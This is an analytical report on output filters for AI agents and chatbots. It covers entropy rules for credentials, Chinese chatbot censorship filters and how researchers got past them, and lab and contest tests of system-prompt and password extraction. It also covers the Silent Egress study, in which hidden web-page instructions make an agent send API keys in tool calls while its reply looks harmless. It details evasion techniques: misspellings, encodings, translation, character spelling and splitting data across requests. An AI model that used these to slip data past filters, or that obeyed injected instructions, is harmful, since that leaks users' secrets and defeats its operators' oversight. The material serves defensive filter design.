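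The exemptions also gave developers a way around the rules. From January 2022, they changed their tools so that connections either opened like permitted traffic or contained a different balance of 0s and 1s. Rebalancing the bits added at most about 17.6% to the data sent. These changes still worked in February 2023. According to later slides by Wu and colleagues, the blocking began two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee and ended on 15 March 2023, two days after Xi Jinping's re-election as president. The censors may have accepted more collateral damage during a politically sensitive period, though the dates alone cannot prove it.

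### Entropy rules on agent outputs

Filters for credentials often use a similar test based on Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the characters in a string are. The entropy is the sum of −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* over the different characters in the string, where *p* is each character's share of the string. The string "aaaaaa111111" has two characters with equal shares, so its entropy is 1 bit per character. A string of 16 different characters has an entropy of 4 bits per character.

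Long English paragraphs also score about 4 bits, so filters test individual unbroken strings instead of whole messages. A string of *n* characters can score at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. Gitleaks, a tool that searches code for credentials, uses a cutoff of 3.5 bits for strings with no known format. An 11-character password can score at most 3.46 bits, so it falls below the cutoff however random it is.

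An entropy rule can catch some leaks that normalisation misses. For example, it could stop Mara Lindqvist's API key even after an agent had encoded it twice, because the result still looks random. But the rule would not stop the note about her divorce, which is in plain English.

Agents also send many harmless strings that look random. A coding agent reports commit identifiers, which are long strings that label versions of a program. Other agents send file hashes, order references and links containing session codes. Compressed files, including most image files, look random too, because compression removes the repetition that makes data predictable.

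*Rare Not Random*, a blog post by the developer of a credential scanner, tested the 3.5-bit cutoff on strings from real code. The cutoff caught 70.4% of the credentials and wrongly flagged about 28,000 other strings, for a precision of 21.1%. The post's alternative divides a string's length by the number of tokens a language model's tokenizer breaks it into. The result is lower for unusual strings than for common words, because unusual strings break into shorter tokens. This measure caught 98.6% of the credentials with a precision of 57.3%. Both methods would probably be less precise on an agent's full output, because the developer started from strings that the dataset had already labelled as possible credentials.

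Some products let operators choose how much random-looking text to allow. ByteChef's *Secret Keys*, documentation for a filter in agent workflows, recommends the permissive setting for text that legitimately contains long random identifiers. The strict setting looks for strings of at least ten characters with at least 3 bits of entropy and at least two types of character. A booking reference made of ten different letters and digits has 3.32 bits of entropy and meets all three conditions.

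Exempting familiar formats reduces false alarms but creates gaps, as it did for the firewall. *secret gate.rs*, the source code of a small open-source filter, exempts all purely hexadecimal strings from its entropy rule because many are hashes or commit identifiers. A credential rewritten in hexadecimal would also be exempt. To close that gap, the filter would have to decode the string and search the result for known credentials.

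It is hard to set a fixed limit on random-looking data when an agent sends files. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* describes a monitor that counts up to 6 bits for each Base64 character toward a limit for each destination. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, enough for 50,000 keys of 160 bits each, so a limit that permits the image is far too high to protect a key. The monitor's design lets operators run such statistical checks in an audit mode to learn what normal traffic looks like before they block anything.

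### When an operator can afford more false alarms

For an agent that sends 2,000 outputs a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces two false alarms, which one person can review in minutes. The 0.6% rate from the Colorado test would produce 12. But if leaks occur in 10 of every million outputs, even the 0.1% rate produces about 100 false alarms for every leak, and the reviewer may stop reading carefully. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* warns that too many false positives make alerts harder to trust and slow down fixes.

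The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example with a million outputs, the filter wrongly blocks about 111 messages for every leak it catches. That is worthwhile if a leak does more than 111 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked message. Leaking a live key to a payment system could easily do that much more harm than blocking a routine status report, but it might not if the blocked message is an urgent medical alert. A single miss usually harms a censor much less, because one more reader seeing a forbidden post rarely matters.

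Operators can reduce the harm from a false alarm by holding a message for review instead of deleting it, and the agent can work on something else in the meantime. They also know what the agent is supposed to do. An assistant that answers questions about opening hours has no reason to send a 40-character random string, so its operator can block all such strings with few false alarms, but the same rule would stop a coding agent from doing ordinary work.

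Applying a strict rule only to certain destinations can reduce false alarms too. Suppose 50,000 of the million outputs go to addresses the agent has never used before, and nine of the ten leaks are among them. Checking only those outputs would produce about 50 false alarms instead of 1,000 and still catch eight leaks on average. This works best for directed leaks, because an attacker often needs the data sent to a new address. An accidental leak can easily go to a regular customer or contractor, and this rule would miss it.

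False alarms are harder to tolerate when an agent performs long tasks without supervision. If a task involves 200 outputs and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the filter will interrupt about 18% of harmless tasks. At 0.6%, it will interrupt about 70%. An operator whose agents work overnight may therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate than one whose staff can release a blocked message immediately.

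## Output filters on Chinese chatbots

Chinese chat programs and social networks filter what people write. Chinese chatbots also filter what their language models write, because the law forbids AI services to generate prohibited political content. Companies train the models to refuse sensitive questions, but the models do not refuse reliably, so the companies add separate filters. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) measured these filters in five public chatbots. This study is closer to the case of AI agents than earlier censorship research is, because the writer is a model that will change its wording on request.

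### Comparing the traffic with the screen

The five services were Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (made by ByteDance), Kimi (Moonshot AI) and Qwen (Alibaba). The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 potentially sensitive questions, and prepared each one in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. A program typed all 240 versions into each service's website with web search available, opening a new chat each time so that earlier questions could not influence the answer. It ran the whole set five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, for a total of 6,000 attempts.

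A refusal by the model can look the same on screen as a block by a filter, so the researchers also recorded and decrypted the traffic between the service and their own browser and compared the text that arrived with the text displayed. When they asked Qwen who leads China, for example, its server sent two sentences naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

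DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen sent explicit error codes when they blocked something. Doubao and Baidu-Chat did not, so the researchers had to infer blocks from pop-up messages and missing text.

| Service | Question versions blocked at least once (of 240) | What reached the user's machine when the output filter acted |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | The full answer, though the page displayed only part of it |
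| Kimi | 117 | Part of the answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Nearly all of the answer, on average |
| Qwen | 62 | Nearly all of the answer, on average |
| Doubao | 14 | Most of the answer, though such blocks were rare |

### Blocking at the input, search and output stages

An input filter checks the question before the service does anything else. It accounted for 89% of Doubao's blocks and 74% of Qwen's.

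If the question passes, the service may search the web. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes blocked the response after the search but before the model wrote anything. By then the search results had reached the user's machine, though Baidu-Chat could also stop before it sent any. Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question. Some of the links led to sites that the national firewall blocks, such as Wikipedia.

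An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. Output filters made 79% of Baidu-Chat's blocks and 62% of DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek's output filter acted far more often when the service had searched the web. Among questions that passed the input filter, DeepSeek answered 88% when it skipped the search and 22% when it completed one. The search results may have put forbidden names into the answers, or DeepSeek may have searched mainly when a question was sensitive. An agent's output also depends on what it has just read, so an operator should test a filter with realistic web pages and documents in the agent's context.

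### Why a filter on streamed text acts late

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and chatbots usually stream the answer, sending each piece as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. The filter can check only the text written so far, and an answer may run for several harmless paragraphs before it reaches a forbidden name. By then the user's machine already has those paragraphs, unless the service held them back.

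Users had noticed answers disappearing before anyone measured the effect. Fortune (2025) described DeepSeek displaying information about the Tiananmen killings and then deleting it, and the German broadcaster DW saw a 662-word answer about Taiwan disappear after a few seconds. The decrypted traffic showed that this was common, as all five services sent partial or full answers to the user's machine in cases where the output filter acted.

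Baidu-Chat's leak instead occurred because its server sent the complete answer and code in the browser hid most of it. A censor may be able to tolerate this, since few people decrypt their own traffic. An agent's operator usually cannot, because the recipient is often a program that reads the raw data and keeps a copy, which remains even if the text is later deleted from a screen.

An operator can avoid the problem by delaying the text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for its Bedrock filter. The default mode holds each chunk until the filter has scanned it, which slows the reply. The other mode sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so unsuitable text can reach the user before the scan finishes.

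A filter needs only a short delay to catch a secret in a known format. The API key of Mara Lindqvist, the bakery owner in the earlier example, has 35 characters. Suppose an agent streams it four characters at a time, and the filter checks all the text so far as each piece arrives. The filter first matches the key at the ninth piece, after the agent has sent 32 characters. If the key uses capital letters, small letters and digits, the three missing characters leave only 238,328 possibilities. If the filter instead holds back the latest 34 characters at all times, it can check the whole key before releasing any of it. This guarantee doesn't extend to a paraphrased secret, which has no fixed length.

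Developers of a filter that judges meaning have to choose how often it checks the text. *SentGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering streamed text, compares checks after every token, after every sentence and after the complete answer. Checking every token gives the earliest warning, but it takes the most computing and often means judging an incomplete sentence. Checking the complete answer gives the filter the full context, but the check comes too late to stop text the service has already streamed.

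*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team that checks every token and raises an alarm after two unsafe tokens in a row. The team tested it on 813 answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence, and the first alarm fell within that sentence in 86% of cases. The classifier did worse on answers that included the model's reasoning, catching the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of them. Alibaba released this classifier for anyone to use, and the company's own chatbot may use a different filter.

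Checking an answer before it is finished reduces accuracy only slightly. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) retested the classifier and reported an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 81.0 out of 100 for a streaming version and 82.1 to 83.6 for versions that read the whole answer. The main drawback is the delay. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the system held back 40 tokens at a time and made the model rewrite any passage the classifier flagged. The share of safe answers to a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, but users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

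### Why output blocks varied between runs

If the input filter of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question, it blocked that question in all five runs. The output filters were much less consistent. Ablove and colleagues report that only 29 of 349 output-blocked queries triggered a block every time.

The figure of 349 must count a question once for each service that blocked it, since there were only 240 question versions. The paper's counts of consistently blocked questions for the individual services add up to 32 rather than 29, perhaps because some questions appear under more than one service. Either total is less than a tenth of the 349. Kimi's output filter acted 203 times on 82 questions, an average of about two and a half of the five runs per question.

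A filter can produce this pattern even if it always treats the same text the same way. The model chooses its words partly at random, so each run gives the filter a different answer to check. Suppose the filter blocks any answer that contains a certain name, and the model uses the name in half of its answers. Over five runs, the filter will block at least one answer 97% of the time, but all five only 3% of the time.

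The most reliably blocked questions support this explanation. It is hard to say who leads China without naming Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek blocked its answers to that question in at least four of five runs in every language. But the search results may also have differed between runs, or the filters may not have caught the same text every time. Having the model repeat one fixed passage many times would help separate these causes.

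An operator who tests an agent's filter once per task can therefore get a misleading result. The agent may write in one run that Lindqvist has had payment trouble "since her divorce", and in the next "since her marriage ended". A rule for the word "divorce" will stop only the first message. A copied API key is the same in every run, so a single test of a credential filter is much more informative.

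Blocking also depended on the language of the question. The input filters blocked almost identical sets of questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen's input filter blocked two English questions about disputed sovereignty, but Qwen usually gave full answers to the same questions in Chinese. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a test of three Chinese chatbots by Reporters Without Borders, found almost no difference between languages. That test counted refusals and answers that followed the official line, so it measured the models' training along with the filters. An agent that translates a document can get past an English word list by accident, so the operator needs entries for every language the agent may write in.

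### Other routes to the models and later tests

The filters are part of the service that offers a model, so someone who reaches the model another way may not encounter them. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba released for anyone to run, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent 646 sensitive topics to a DeepSeek model through the company's API, and only 12 produced an error or an empty answer. On DeepSeek's website, by comparison, 37% of the question versions were blocked at least once. The questions and models differed, so the filter may not explain the whole gap. Still, operators who build agents on an API should not assume that it includes the public chatbot's filters.

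The chatbots have changed since March 2025. In their conference slides, Ablove and colleagues note that the services changed even during the study and the leaks may not last. Some later tests suggest that the basic arrangement survived for a while. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* reports that in November 2025 DeepSeek still began answers on labour rights and then deleted them. The services also continued to differ in what they suppressed. When the China Media Project asked about the trial of two Chinese activists, DeepSeek refused to discuss it, while Doubao and Baidu's chatbot Ernie gave detailed answers.

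More recent models often replace a sensitive answer with official rhetoric. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, reports an April 2026 test of four models. When asked about sensitive topics in other countries, Kimi K2.5 recited Chinese government positions in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. The test used an outside service that gives programs access to many models, so it can't show what filters the chat apps now use. None of these later tests compared decrypted traffic with the screen, so it is unknown whether the hidden text still reaches users.

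### Evasion with the model's help

Ablove and colleagues also managed to get every blocked question past the filters. Input filters had blocked 41 different questions, and output filters had blocked 197.

To get past the input filters, they tested words from each question separately and in combination until they knew which ones caused the block. They then misspelled those words in English, or replaced them with homophones in Chinese, and kept trying until the question passed.

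The output filters were harder to evade because the researchers could not edit the model's answer themselves, so they asked the model to do it. With their experts, they listed words that the answer would probably contain, and told the model to use substitutes for them or, failing that, to misspell everything. The models followed these instructions, and the answers that got through were still relevant to the questions. In 36% of the final questions, the researchers also had to disguise a word in the request itself because an input filter blocked it.

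The theorem by Glukhov and colleagues, discussed earlier, assumes that a model can apply any reversible rewriting that a user describes. These public chatbots could apply very simple ones, which was enough to evade the filters. The filters' owners had trained the models to follow instructions, and that training also helped users evade the filters.

The researchers used a partly automated process that revised each request until it passed, and they could see at once whether an attempt had worked. Their perfect success rate shows that every one of these blocks could be bypassed. It doesn't measure how often a first attempt would succeed, which is the relevant rate for an attacker who gets only one.

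### Keyword lists or trained classifiers

The evidence of keyword matching is much stronger for the input filters. Every question they blocked contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter on its own, much like the combination rules on WeChat. A trained classifier might also react to a few sensitive words without context, so the test does not rule one out.

The researchers showed only that answers passed the output filters after the model had changed their wording. One would expect this from a keyword list, but odd spellings can also confuse a trained classifier.

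Official rules don't settle the question either. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for AI services, requires providers to check users' input with keywords, classifiers and other means. Its appendix describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Its main text calls for keyword checks on output where the model runs on the user's own device. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, but it took effect in November 2025, months after the measurements.

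Gazzetta argues that DeepSeek's filter responds to an answer's meaning rather than its particular words, based on pairs of similar statements in which one was blocked and the other passed. But most of the blocked statements contain phrases such as "independent trade unions" or "regime collapse" that the passing versions lack, so a keyword list could produce the same results. A better test would keep the suspicious phrases and change what the statements mean.

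### What this means for an agent under prompt injection

An attacker may use a prompt injection to make an agent disguise data before sending it, and the chatbot study shows that a simple disguise can get past a commercial filter. The attacker does not need access to the filter, because the model rewrites the text before the filter checks it.

An injected instruction is less likely to reach that point. The researchers typed their requests as ordinary users, whom a chatbot is supposed to obey, whereas an agent may ignore an instruction it finds in a web page. An attacker may also not be able to tell whether an attempt was blocked, which makes it hard to adjust the request step by step unless the attacker can buy the same filter and test requests on it.

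The disguise also has to suit the data. Readers can understand text about Chinese politics when names are misspelled, and they could also understand a misspelled account of Lindqvist's divorce. An API key would need a disguise that can be reversed exactly, and the chatbot study did not test that kind.

The evasion results have little bearing on accidental leaks, since nobody is asking the model to change its wording. The undisguised questions are a closer comparison, but they cannot be used to measure the filters' recall, because outsiders do not know which answers the censors wanted to stop. The delay in filtering streamed text matters for both evasion and accidental leaks. If an agent streams Lindqvist's record to a contractor's system and the filter reacts only at the API key, the contractor already has her name, her arrears and anything else that came before the key.

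## Laboratory tests of filters that guard a secret held by a language model

Outsiders cannot measure how much a Chinese chatbot's filter misses, but researchers can measure how much a filter misses in a laboratory test, because they choose the secret. They give it to a language model, filter what the model writes, and count how often the secret gets out anyway. Most of the models in these tests are small or several years old. A common way past a filter is to ask the model to disguise the secret, and newer models may do this better because they are better at following complicated instructions.

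### Near-copies that pass an exact-match filter

A model can leak text it memorised in training. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested an option in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot that blocks suggestions matching public code. The filter blocked a well-known function when they prompted for it in its original form, but not when they changed the style of the prompt, for instance by giving the variables French names. Even without such changes, Copilot produced some near-copies that passed the filter because they differed from the original in a few capitals, spaces or small errors.

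GitHub does not publish how its filter works, so the researchers built their own for GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data. They listed runs of ten tokens that appeared at least ten times in that data. If the model's next token would complete a listed run, the filter blocks that token and the model picks another. This made the output less similar to the training text, but some passages were still recognisable copies. After one change, the model can return to the original wording for nine tokens before the filter acts again, so the copy may differ in only about one token in ten.

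In tests without a filter, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorised passages when they counted near-copies as well as exact ones. An exact-match filter would therefore have missed up to half of them, even though nobody was trying to evade it. A filter on an agent has the same weakness if it replaces matched text and lets the model continue, because a customer record with one word in ten changed is still readable.

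Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested a filter meant to stop attackers from extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation. The filter returned an empty reply whenever the model's answer shared a run of five words with the prompt. The simulated attacker sent a fixed list of requests, 105 per prompt for most models, and an attack succeeded if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt. With the filter on, the success rate fell to zero for all three models they name.

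They then changed the requests to ask for disguised text, with a symbol between the words or the letters shifted along the alphabet. The smallest model, Alpaca-7B, leaked almost none of the prompts, down from 68% without a filter. Vicuna-33B leaked 35%, down from 94%, and Llama-2-chat-70B leaked 72%, down from 95%.

Most of the successes came from the added symbols, because none of the three models could shift letters reliably. A filter that removed the symbols before matching would have stopped much of this attack, so the 72% figure applies only to a filter without normalisation. But models have become better at disguising text. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-4 could already write Base64 in 2023.

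Translation worked against commercial chatbots. Microsoft's Bing Chat revealed its system prompt in Japanese, although the same request in English failed, probably because a filter was searching for the English text. An attacker can translate such a reply back into English with little loss of meaning. An API key has no translation, so a model answering in Japanese would normally write the key unchanged, and a filter that searches for the exact key would still find it.

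Models reveal secrets in some disguised formats much more often than in others. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote system prompts containing details such as keys and internal policies, and kept 46 that the models did not reveal when asked directly. They then asked seven models for the same instructions in various formats, once per format. Requests for YAML, a plain-text format for configuration files, extracted at least part of the instructions in 50–96% of cases, depending on the model. Requests for Base64 did so in only 4–26%.

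The study did not include a string filter, but its results suggest that filters and refusals would often fail on different requests. A key written in YAML keeps its ordinary characters, so an exact-match filter would find it. Base64 hides the key from a filter that does not decode it, but the models seldom gave the key in that form. A filter would still miss many of the leaks that Sahu and colleagues counted, because they included paraphrased instructions.

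A reasoning model also rewrote the system prompts to include explicit rules against partial disclosure and re-encoding. Base64 leaks fell to 4% or less in every model. YAML leaks fell from 61% to 4% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% in GPT-4.1-mini. An operator can make this change without retraining the model, but its effect depends on the model.

### Filters written by people who expected an attack

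*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams wrote defences and then attacked each other's. The secret was a random six-character code in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2. A defence could include extra instructions, a short program that edited the model's replies, and a second language model that also edited them. The organisers accepted 44 defences that still let the chatbot answer ordinary questions, and attackers broke every one at least once.

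All three winning teams filtered more than the exact code. One team's program also searched for the code in Base64, base32 and hexadecimal. Another looked for versions with a character missing. The third scrambled the capitalisation of GPT-3.5's replies and had a second model restore it, so any leaked code lost its original capitalisation. All three teams also planted false codes in the system prompt. Attackers had the model spell out the code character by character, turn it into numbers, or use whole words to stand for letters. They learned to recognise the false codes because these stayed the same from chat to chat.

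The contest limited each filter program to 512 characters, so the filters could undo far fewer encodings than a commercial filter can. But the defenders had an advantage over most operators because they had to protect only one short string and knew exactly what it was.

Six of the seven best defences used Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following instructions to keep the code secret. One winning team attributed this to GPT-3.5's ability to disguise the code in complicated ways once an attacker had got it to break those instructions. Llama-2 broke them more easily but usually changed the code only slightly, so the filter caught it. The experiments with Vicuna and Llama-2-chat also suggest that a string filter protects less as the model behind it becomes more capable.

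A larger test used Gandalf, an online game run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a password. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that ran in the game for about five weeks in late 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players. The software assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three chatbots: a general assistant, a summariser, or one meant to discuss only wizards. Players knew roughly which defence they faced and could try as often as they liked.

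| Defence | Sessions in which the player got the password | Average prompts per success | Ordinary requests wrongly blocked | Borderline requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction to keep the secret | 19–80% | 4–10 | 0–3% | 0–6% |
| Short instruction and string check | 34–59% | 10–22 | 2–9% | 24–28% |
| Short instruction and a second model as checker | 12–85% | 4–36 | 0.3–7% | 2–14% |
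| Long, detailed instruction | 1–42% | 13–139 | 0.1–6% | 4–20% |
| String check, checker and long instruction | 0–42% | 2–87 | 2–11% | 26–42% |

The ranges cover the models and, in the first two columns of figures, the chatbots. The string check blocked any reply that contained the password. It also blocked players' messages for certain wording, such as any use of the word "secret" with the general assistant, so these results do not measure an output filter alone. Pfister and colleagues warn against ranking the defences, because they put more work into some than others. Players also had to beat the short instruction before they reached the string check, so the players who attacked the string check were more skilled.

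Of the players who had beaten all the earlier levels, 3–6% beat the level with the combined defence. The session figures are less favourable, with a success rate of 42% for one pairing of model and chatbot, but too few people reached this level for a precise estimate.

The researchers tested whether the defences overlapped by sending players' final prompts through the string check, the checker and the long instruction separately. All three blocked only about 15% of the prompts, while at least one blocked 87%. Using them together therefore stopped many more attacks, but also blocked 38% of the borderline requests, which were harmless questions about subjects such as ciphers and passwords.

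Gandalf's passwords were English words, so a player could often guess one from a rhyme, a definition or a story about it. Requests for such partial information were among the most successful attacks on the general assistant and the wizard chatbot. These requests would be of little use against a random API key, because a hint about one character does not help an attacker guess the others.

The experiment also provides some evidence on accidental leaks. Pfister and colleagues sent the general assistant 1,060 harmless prompts. With no defence, GPT-3.5 openly announced the password in 3.9% of its answers and GPT-4 in 1.1%. The short instruction stopped these announcements, but GPT-4 still used the password as an ordinary word in about 3% of answers, for example by describing a band's musicianship as "impeccable". With the string check on, the password never appeared, but this was almost guaranteed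 because the researchers searched the answers for the same string that the filter blocked.

### Tool calls that a reply filter does not check

All of these tests checked for the secret in the model's reply to the user. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) instead recorded what an agent sent over the network. In the test, a user asks the agent to summarise a web page. The software fetches the page and passes its text to the model, including parts readers may never see, such as the description meant for search engines. An instruction hidden in one of these parts tells the agent to make a web request that includes sensitive data, such as an API key.

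The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). In 95% of the successful attacks, its reply to the user looked harmless. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted that server.

The reply can omit a leaked key because the model writes the tool call and the reply as separate pieces of text, and the user's task doesn't require it to mention the key again after the call. Suppose a supplier's agent has bakery owner Mara Lindqvist's record in its context and summarises a page from a flour wholesaler. The agent may send her API key out in a web address and then write a reply that contains only flour prices. A filter on replies would miss the leak, however many encodings it could undo, because the key was never in the text it checked.

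The researchers also had the hidden instruction split the data into four pieces and send each in a separate request, so that no single request contained the whole secret. The share of runs in which the agent contacted the server fell from 99% to 77%, and the share in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. The paper presents the second drop as evidence that splitting makes a leak harder to detect, but the small model may have sent the wrong data in many runs. The paper also reports sensitive data among the first three requests in only 16% of runs, which is impossible if the first request alone contained it in 26%, so there is an error somewhere in these figures.

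In a further test, a keyword filter checked the web addresses for terms such as "password" and "api_key". No data got out in 30 runs, but the filter acted in only 7. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the data, but reformatted data should have passed the filter and reached the server. It is therefore unclear what prevented a leak in the other 23 runs. The result for a destination allowlist is easier to interpret because the agent tried to contact the attacker's server in all 30 runs and the allowlist blocked every attempt.

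The 88% comes from a test of one small model, qwen2.5:7b, with minimal instructions and the secret in plain view, so it is not an estimate for commercial agents. A larger model might be better at ignoring the hidden instruction or at carrying it out. Whatever the exact percentage, any agent that can make web requests can send data without mentioning it in its reply to the user.

### One attempt or many

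In the 2024 contest, attackers extracted a code in only 4% of the 137,063 chats, but each team could try many times. In 610 of the 1,186 pairings of a team with a defence (51%), the team extracted a code at least once. These counts include rehearsals as well as scored attempts.

The teams averaged about 116 chats per pairing. If each chat had an independent 4% chance of success, 116 chats would include at least one success 99% of the time. The real figure was much lower because successes came in clusters. A team could reuse a working method once it found one, but could fail a hundred times without one. The 4% rate is therefore a poor estimate of the chances of an attacker who makes a single attempt with a method that already works.

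Sahu's results show a similar pattern. With GPT-4.1-mini, four disguises that altered individual characters extracted 9%, 9%, 30% and 35% of the system prompts. If each disguise had succeeded independently of the others, at least one would have worked on 62% of the prompts. The paper gives a combined figure of 41%, which appears to be the share of prompts that at least one disguise extracted. Some prompts were evidently easy to extract with several disguises, while none of the four worked on others.

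Retries help attackers more when they can see how the filter responded. In the contest, some filters changed their behaviour only when a reply contained the real code. Attackers exploited this to check a code without using any of their ten permitted guesses. Filters that replaced the code's characters wherever they appeared also leaked information, because attackers could ask harmless questions and notice which characters were missing from the answers. An operator can avoid this second leak by blocking the whole reply instead of editing it, but the attacker still learns from a block that something matched.

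Operators can also limit the number of attempts. Pfister and colleagues calculated that, with the combined defence, ending a session after three blocked messages would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every defence when each message was judged separately. The limit would also cut off some honest users. With GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly blocked 1.9% of ordinary requests and 26% of borderline ones. If these errors were independent, a limit of three blocks would cut short a ten-message conversation for fewer than one in 1,000 users with ordinary questions, but for about half of those with borderline ones. An attacker who can open new accounts can start again, so the limit has to cover more than one session.

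An attacker who plants a prompt injection in a web page may not learn whether a filter blocked an attempt, and may get only one attempt each time an agent reads the page. But in the *Silent Egress* test, one page visit was usually enough because nothing checked the tool call. A page that many agents read also gives the attacker many attempts, even if each operator sees only one.

### Whether contests exaggerate the risk

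Thousands of people attacked Gandalf for fun, and the 2024 contest offered cash prizes and published a list of targets. Few companies' agents will attract that much effort. The number of defences broken at least once also rises with the number of people trying, so the finding that all 44 were broken partly reflects the size of the contest.

The results for individual players are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on many people attacking the same filter. In Gandalf, a player facing the string check got the password in 34–59% of sessions, usually within a couple of dozen prompts. These players had already passed the easier levels, so they were more skilled or persistent than average.

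An attacker can also do most of the trying in advance. The contest had an official stage for this, in which teams could chat with each defence as often as they liked before making scored attempts, with random codes in place of the real one. In the scored stage, each extra chat lowered a team's score, so teams had good reason to find a working method first. Many attempts followed a shared template. The first 20 characters of the 5,461 successful chats included only 408 different openings.

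*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) describes a system in which language models generate new attacks and test each one for ten rounds against every level of a rebuilt Gandalf. An attacker with a copy of a company's filter could automate rehearsals in the same way and pay only for the computing time.

Rehearsing an attack on a copy of a system helps only if the copy resembles the target. An attacker can download an open-source filter or subscribe to a commercial one, and can often use the same language model as the operator. The operator's own instructions, settings and list of approved addresses are harder to obtain. The contest's organisers promised attackers that the model and defences would not change between rehearsal and scoring, but operators are free to change theirs.

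Attackers can fail even after many attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, described earlier, a filter that knew the exact secrets let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The contests also used toy secrets, so their results could overstate or understate how well filters protect real ones. A six-character code is easier for a model to spell out without error than a 40-character key, and an English word is easier to guess from hints, but either is far easier to filter than a customer's medical history.

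Replacing keys often makes a stolen key useless sooner but gives little protection against a rehearsed attack. The contest's attackers practised on random codes and then extracted codes they had never seen, because their methods depended on the filter and the model, not on the particular secret. To make a rehearsed method fail, an operator has to change something the method depends on, such as the encodings the filter decodes or the addresses the agent can reach.

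## Credential filters in software development and leaks from deployed agents

Credentials that leak from software projects should be the most favourable case for a string filter. They usually get out by accident. For example, a programmer may paste an API key into a file to test something, forget about it and upload the file. The key is not disguised, and many keys have a fixed prefix or a checksum. In the laboratory tests, by contrast, people tried to extract a secret and often disguised it.

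### Push protection on GitHub

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, has a secret scanner that searches the stored code for credentials by their format. Push protection checks each upload (a "push") before GitHub accepts it. If it finds a credential, GitHub rejects the upload and tells the programmer what it found and where. The programmer can remove the credential and try again, or override the block.

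GitHub designed push protection to cause few false alarms, accepting that it would miss more secrets. It blocks only types of secret with low false-positive rates, according to GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023). In *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024), GitHub reported more than a million leaked secrets in public projects in the first eight weeks of that year and announced that it was turning push protection on by default for those projects. About a year later, GitHub said that the default had blocked millions of secrets.

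Those millions are good evidence that a string filter can stop accidents on a large scale, but they don't measure the share of accidents it stops. GitHub also counted more than 39 million leaked secrets in 2024, or about 74 a minute, and said that push protection blocked "several" a minute. The two counts may cover different projects and types of secret, so their ratio would not give the filter's recall.

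GitGuardian, which sells a secret scanner, counted 28.6 million new secrets in public uploads to GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). The count comes from scanning, so it leaves out any secret that the scanner did not recognise.

### How accurate secret scanners are

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared nine scanners on 818 public projects. The projects contained 15,084 credentials, 4,457 of them distinct.

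*IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used issue reports, the messages in which people describe faults in a program. These mix prose with pasted logs and code, as an agent's messages often do. The researchers also tested their own tool, IssueGuard, which finds possible credentials with regular expressions, then uses a small language model to judge from the surrounding text whether each one is real.

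| Test material | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (2023 study) | GitHub | 75% | 36% |
| Code (2023 study) | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| Code (2023 study) | TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| Issue reports (2026 study) | Gitleaks | 49% | 90% |
| Issue reports (2026 study) | TruffleHog | 55% | 94% |
| Issue reports (2026 study) | IssueGuard | 92% | 93% |

The recall figures for code count each distinct secret once. The two studies used different material and different versions of the scanners, so TruffleHog's higher scores in 2026 do not prove that it improved.

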